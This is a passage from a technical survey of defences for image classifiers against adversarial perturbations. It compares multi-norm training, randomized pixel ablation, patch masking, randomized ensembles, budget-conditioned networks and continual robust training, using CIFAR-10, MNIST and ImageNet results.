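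Setups that did well in one kind of test usually did well in the others, with an average rank correlation of about 0.8. This is compatible with a conflict between norms, because a better starting network can improve every result even if training it under another norm would improve some results and worsen others. The corruptions are also random, and Kang and colleagues had found that optimised snow and fog do far more damage than random versions.

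In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) return to training under several norms at once. They train separate copies of a network, each under a different norm, such as the maximum or Euclidean norm, and keep a running average of the copies' weights. After an initial phase, they periodically reset every copy to this average and then continue training each under its own norm. The final classifier is the averaged network, which is no larger than a single copy.

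The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a wide residual network. The budgets are 8/255 for the maximum norm and 128/255 for the Euclidean norm. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

| Training | Unaltered images | Maximum norm | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm only | 87.32% | 46.11% | 53.97% |
| Both norms, averaging the errors | 87.55% | 45.62% | 63.01% |
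| Multi steepest descent | 86.27% | 46.65% | 67.12% |
| Averaged copies, unaltered images and maximum norm | 91.03% | 52.91% | 58.95% |
| Averaged copies, both norms | 88.10% | 53.29% | 68.07% |

The last two rows separate the effect of averaging copies from that of adding a norm. Averaging improves robustness under the maximum norm even when the second copy trains only on unaltered images. Training that copy under the Euclidean norm instead raises Euclidean robustness by 9 percentage points without reducing robustness under the maximum norm, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 3 points. At these budgets, a single network can therefore resist perturbations under both norms without an obvious conflict between them.

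Wang and colleagues report a "union" robustness of 60.68% for the last method, but this is the average of its accuracies under the two norms. An attacker who can choose the norm would choose the maximum norm and reduce accuracy to 53.29%. An attacker who chooses the more damaging norm for each image could reduce accuracy further.

The benefit was much smaller on ImageNet. The averaged network reached 39.76% under the maximum norm (budget 4/255) and 62.64% under the Euclidean norm (budget 64/255), while ordinary adversarial training under the maximum norm alone reached 38.14% and 62.30%. Robustness to one norm carried over almost completely to the other, so these two norms at these budgets are a milder test of robustness to an unknown metric than the elastic warping in MultiRobustBench.

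## Experiments with voting, larger models and later updates

Adding attacks to training helped image classifiers, but they remained vulnerable to attacks not included in training. The theory suggests voting over many redundant readings of an input, using a larger model, or waiting for information about the metric before choosing a classifier.

### Voting over partly hidden images

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, classify many copies of an image, each showing only a few randomly chosen pixels. The hidden pixels get a value that means "missing" and differs from every colour. One network labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

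The method defends against an attacker who can change a limited number of pixels in any way. The attacker can affect only the votes of copies that show at least one changed pixel, because every other copy is the same before and after the attack.

In the best setup for MNIST, each copy shows 45 of the 784 pixels, so any given pixel appears in 45/784 = 5.7% of the copies. Eight changed pixels can affect at most 8 × 5.7% = 46% of the votes, and fewer in practice because some copies show several of them. Counting each copy once gives

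share of votes affected = 1 − C(776, 45) / C(784, 45) ≈ 38%

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b pixels out of a. If the correct label gets more than 88% of the votes on the original image, it therefore keeps more than half after any change to eight pixels.

There are far too many possible copies to check them all, so Levine and Feizi use 1,000 random copies to find the leading label and 10,000 more to estimate its share of the votes. This gives each certificate 95% confidence. The table shows how the number of visible pixels affects the result. The third column is calculated from the formula.

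| Pixels shown per copy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Votes that eight changed pixels can affect | Changed pixels withstood by the median image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.32% | 5% | none |
| 25 | 93.05% | 23% | 5 |
| 45 | 96.72% | 38% | 8 |
| 100 | 98.75% | 67% | 4 |

Showing more pixels makes each vote more accurate but lets the attacker affect more votes. With 100 pixels shown, even a unanimous vote doesn't guarantee that the label will stay the same if the attacker changes eight pixels.

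The certificate holds whichever eight pixels the attacker picks, even if the attacker studies the network first. On certified images, the classifier is therefore robust in the hidden-metric game under every metric that protects all but eight pixels. The extra votes take more computing time but no more storage, because the same network labels every copy. In the encrypted problem, each extra vote requires another stored key.

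The strongest attack Levine and Feizi tried had to change 31 pixels in the median image. In an earlier study they cite, the same attack needed 9 pixels for an undefended network and only 4 for Madry's network, which resists small changes to every pixel. Training under the maximum norm may therefore have made that network easier to fool with a few large changes.

Photographs are harder to classify robustly. On CIFAR-10, the median image withstands changes to 7 of its 1,024 pixels, and accuracy on unaltered images is 78.25%, compared with 93.02% for an undefended network. On ImageNet, the median image withstands changes to 16 of its 50,176 pixels, and accuracy is 61.00%, compared with 76.15% undefended. The certificates don't cover faint noise on every pixel, or moving a digit by one pixel when that flips 49 pixels.

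### Masking a patch

A defender can guarantee more when the changed pixels must lie close together. In a patch attack, the attacker replaces one square region with anything at all, like a sticker on a road sign. *PatchCleanser* (2021) defends against this with a set of masks that each hide part of the image. As *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) explains, at least one of the masks must cover the whole patch, wherever it is. The defence then works as follows:

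1. Apply each mask to the image and label the masked copies. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each copy with a minority label and apply every mask to it as a second mask. If the label never changes, return it.
3. If no minority label survives the second round, return the majority label.

This always gives the right answer for an image that the network labels correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose the image shows a cat and the patch makes the network label many copies "dog". One first-round mask covers the patch, so at least one copy is labelled "cat" and the labels cannot all be "dog". A copy labelled "dog" fails the second round because one of the second masks covers the patch and changes the label to "cat". If "cat" is the minority label, the copy whose first mask covers the patch passes the second round. A plain majority vote could fail because the patch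 may remain visible in most copies.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser has 83.9% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images and a guaranteed 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. In a 224 × 224 image, such a patch changes about 1,000 pixels, compared with the 16 scattered pixels in randomized ablation. But the defender must know the patch's maximum size and that the attacker is limited to one, because two patches in opposite corners could escape every mask.

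### Why the encrypted problem is easier to defend

In the encrypted problem, each feature contains the full label and the metric guarantees an intact majority.

Each copy must show dozens of pixels to be useful, because one pixel reveals almost nothing about which digit an image shows. Each changed pixel therefore affects dozens of times as many votes as it would if each copy showed only one. With 45 of the 784 pixels shown, even a unanimous vote can withstand at most 11 changes. If every pixel revealed the label by itself, each copy could show a single pixel and the vote would withstand 391. The metric doesn't guarantee that the vote will be lopsided enough, so the defender has to check this separately for every image.

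### Ensembles that fail together

Each network in an ensemble sees the entire image, so one change to the image can fool several of them at once. Counting their votes therefore gives no guarantee like the one for masked copies.

A randomized ensemble picks one of its networks at random for each input, so the attacker cannot know which one will be used. In 2020, Pinot and colleagues trained one network by ordinary adversarial training and a second on images altered to fool the first. Choosing randomly between the two seemed to raise robust accuracy from 45.7% to 61.1% for a small network on CIFAR-10, with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255.

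Dbouk and Shanbhag, in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that the attack used in this test was too weak. It moved each input in the direction that most increased the average error of the two networks, which may fool neither of them. Suppose the Euclidean budget is 1, moving an input 0.9 to the right fools the first network, and moving it 0.9 upward fools the second. The attack on the average moves the input diagonally, about 0.71 to the right and 0.71 upward, and both networks still classify it correctly. Moving it 0.9 to the right instead would fool the ensemble whenever it picked the first network.

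Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack goes through the networks one at a time. It adjusts the current perturbation to fool the next network and keeps the adjustment only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. This attack reduced the ensemble's robust accuracy to 40.7%, below that of the single network. The ensemble also did worse than a single network for four other architectures and under the Euclidean norm. They also varied how often the ensemble picked each network, and found it was most robust when it always picked the first.

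They also attacked an ensemble of three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network was about 87% accurate on images altered to fool one of the others, which suggested that attacks rarely carried over. The weaker attack left the ensemble with 43.4% accuracy, but the new one reduced this to 14.9%. On average, 0.45 of the three networks were therefore still right on each altered image. A majority vote needs at least two to be right, so it would have been correct on at most 22% of these images.

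Combining networks trained for different budgets also works poorly. Hou and Liu tested an ensemble with five times as many parameters as a single network. At a budget of 8/255, the ensemble was 20.13% accurate, while a single network trained for that budget reached 43.10%. The networks trained for smaller budgets may have outvoted the one that could resist the attack.

### Larger networks, more data and longer training

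The theorem on model size shows that a small model must fail in the encrypted problem. This does not mean that enlarging an image network will make it robust, since ordinary training may not use the extra capacity for robustness.

For MultiRobustBench, Dai and colleagues trained networks with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers on CIFAR-10. They trained each size under LPIPS, the maximum norm, the Euclidean norm, and a combination of the L1, Euclidean and maximum norms. The networks with 18 or 34 layers generally had the best competitiveness ratios, on average and for the worst attack. With maximum-norm training, the 101-layer network was much more accurate on unaltered images but less robust across the attacks. Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks overfit to the attacks they train on.

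Extra synthetic images and longer training raised the average ratio under all four kinds of training, but their effect on the worst-case ratio varied.

| Metric used in training | Worst case with extra images | Worst case with longer training |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | little change | falls |
| Maximum norm | little change | falls early, then stays level |
| Euclidean norm | falls | falls early, then stays level |
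| Three norms together | rises | falls early, then declines slowly |

An untrained network guesses, so it is right about 10% of the time even under the worst attack. This accuracy falls early in training because, as the network learns to use the image, it also becomes vulnerable to changes in the image. Elastic warping caused the later decline under LPIPS, and the decline persisted even when training included that attack.

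*A Guide to Robust Generalization* reports the opposite result for network size. Its best setup used a network with 80 to 90 million parameters and had an average accuracy of 66%. The top-ranked setups averaged only 53% for networks with 5 to 10 million parameters and 55% for those with 25 to 30 million.

Pretraining may explain part of the disagreement, because Dai and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on small images. The best large network in the guide was also pretrained on a larger dataset than the best small one, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of size. The guide does not report accuracy under the worst attack, which is the figure that matters most when the attacker picks the metric.

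Neither study measures how the necessary network size grows with the number of perturbation types. Dai and colleagues come closest by comparing the same four sizes under single-metric and three-norm training, and the smaller networks did better in both cases. A direct test of the theorem's prediction would be to find the smallest network that reaches a fixed accuracy as the number of perturbation types increases.

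### Networks that receive the budget as an input

Hou and Liu's single network for all budgets has a simpler version of the classifier's advantage in the late-reveal game. A small extra network turns the budget into a scale and an offset for each group of internal features. This adds only 4.6% to the parameter count, so one network can replace a collection of specialists.

The next table shows CIFAR-10 results when the input is wrong. The columns give the attacker's true budget, and the attack is projected gradient descent.

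| Budget entered | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.85% | 44.93% | 11.68% |
| 1/255 | 92.86% | 58.06% | 22.16% |
| 8/255 | 87.44% | 69.80% | 45.16% |
| The true budget | 93.85% | 66.36% | 45.16% |

Entering too small a budget reduces accuracy drastically, but entering too large a one reduces it only slightly. Compared with entering the true budget, always entering 8/255 lowers accuracy by about 6 percentage points on unaltered images but raises it against an attack of 4/255. Knowing the true budget raises average accuracy over the five budgets tested by only 1.5 points, from 73.14% with 8/255 always entered to 74.66%.

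Uncertainty about the attacker's budget is easy to handle, because the defender can safely assume the largest budget, which allows every change that a smaller one does. The defender has no such safe assumption when they don't know whether the attacker will use pixel noise or rotation.

Stronger attacks also remove much of the network's advantage over specialists. Under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, the network is 25.28% accurate, compared with 31.29% for the specialist. With a larger architecture, the figures are 24.47% and 37.51%. These results contradict Hou and Liu's claim that the network matches or beats the best specialist at every budget.

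### Updating the network after each new attack

A defender can also wait for a new attack to appear and then retrain. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) allow the defender a grace period after each new attack, during which a higher error rate is acceptable. To make the updates quick, they train the existing network for 10 more passes through the data, compared with up to 100 for the initial training.

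In the main experiment on CIFAR-10, the defender at first knows only about Euclidean changes. Small pixel movements, maximum-norm changes and colour shifts then appear one after another. Updating the network on the newest attack alone makes it less accurate under earlier ones. Accuracy under Euclidean changes fell from 69.70% to 45.45% after the update on pixel movements, and accuracy under pixel movements fell from 54.50% to 11.17% after the next update, on maximum-norm changes. In the online model of successive attacks, the learner makes at most a fixed number of mistakes, but that guarantee doesn't cover a network that loses accuracy on earlier attacks.

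To reduce forgetting, the researchers add a penalty based on the network's output scores, the numbers it computes for each class before choosing a label. Let L₁ and L₂ be the network's average losses (a measure of error) under two attacks, and let D₁ and D₂ be the average over images of the largest distance that each attack can move the scores. They prove that, with high probability,

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M · (D₁ + D₂) + sampling error

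where M limits how quickly the loss can change with the scores. The penalty makes D small for the attack used in training. The bound also contains the corresponding distance for the other attack, which may be one the defender has never seen, so the theorem does not guarantee that the penalty will help against new attacks.

The penalty helped in this experiment. With it, updating only on pixel movements reduced Euclidean accuracy from 69.84% to 62.22%, a much smaller loss than before. The next table compares ways of handling all four attacks. "Worst attack" means the attacker chooses the most damaging of the four for each image. The hours for updated networks include the initial training.

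| Method | Unaltered images | Average over attacks | Worst attack | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch, most damaging attack | 84.30% | 54.18% | 37.44% | 61.1 |
| Train from scratch, random attack | 86.32% | 54.27% | 30.76% | 13.2 |
| Update on the newest attack only | 90.41% | 42.26% | 2.49% | 16.1 |
| Update on the most damaging known attack | 83.64% | 57.71% | 36.02% | 26.8 |
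| Update on a mix of known attacks, with penalty | 87.62% | 58.85% | 34.92% | 26.9 |

The last method does best on average and takes less than half as long as the most thorough training from scratch. But updating on the most damaging known attack, without any penalty, takes the same total time and does slightly better against the worst attack. The mixed method's main advantage is faster updates. The final update took 3.4 hours instead of 8.5, which gives attackers less time to exploit the old network, but the initial training takes about twice as long.

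Much of the benefit came before any update. After training only on Euclidean changes, the network with the penalty had 31.27% accuracy under the worst of the four attacks, compared with 1.24% without the penalty. Three updates raised the penalized network's worst-case accuracy only to 34.92%, and not steadily. The first update, on pixel movements, lowered its accuracy under maximum-norm changes, which the defender had not yet seen, from 34.00% to 15.36%.

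The penalty also protects less well against more types of attack. In a test with twelve attack types and half the penalty strength, it raised accuracy under the worst attack from 0.10% to only 5.94%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch on all the attacks gave better results than updating.
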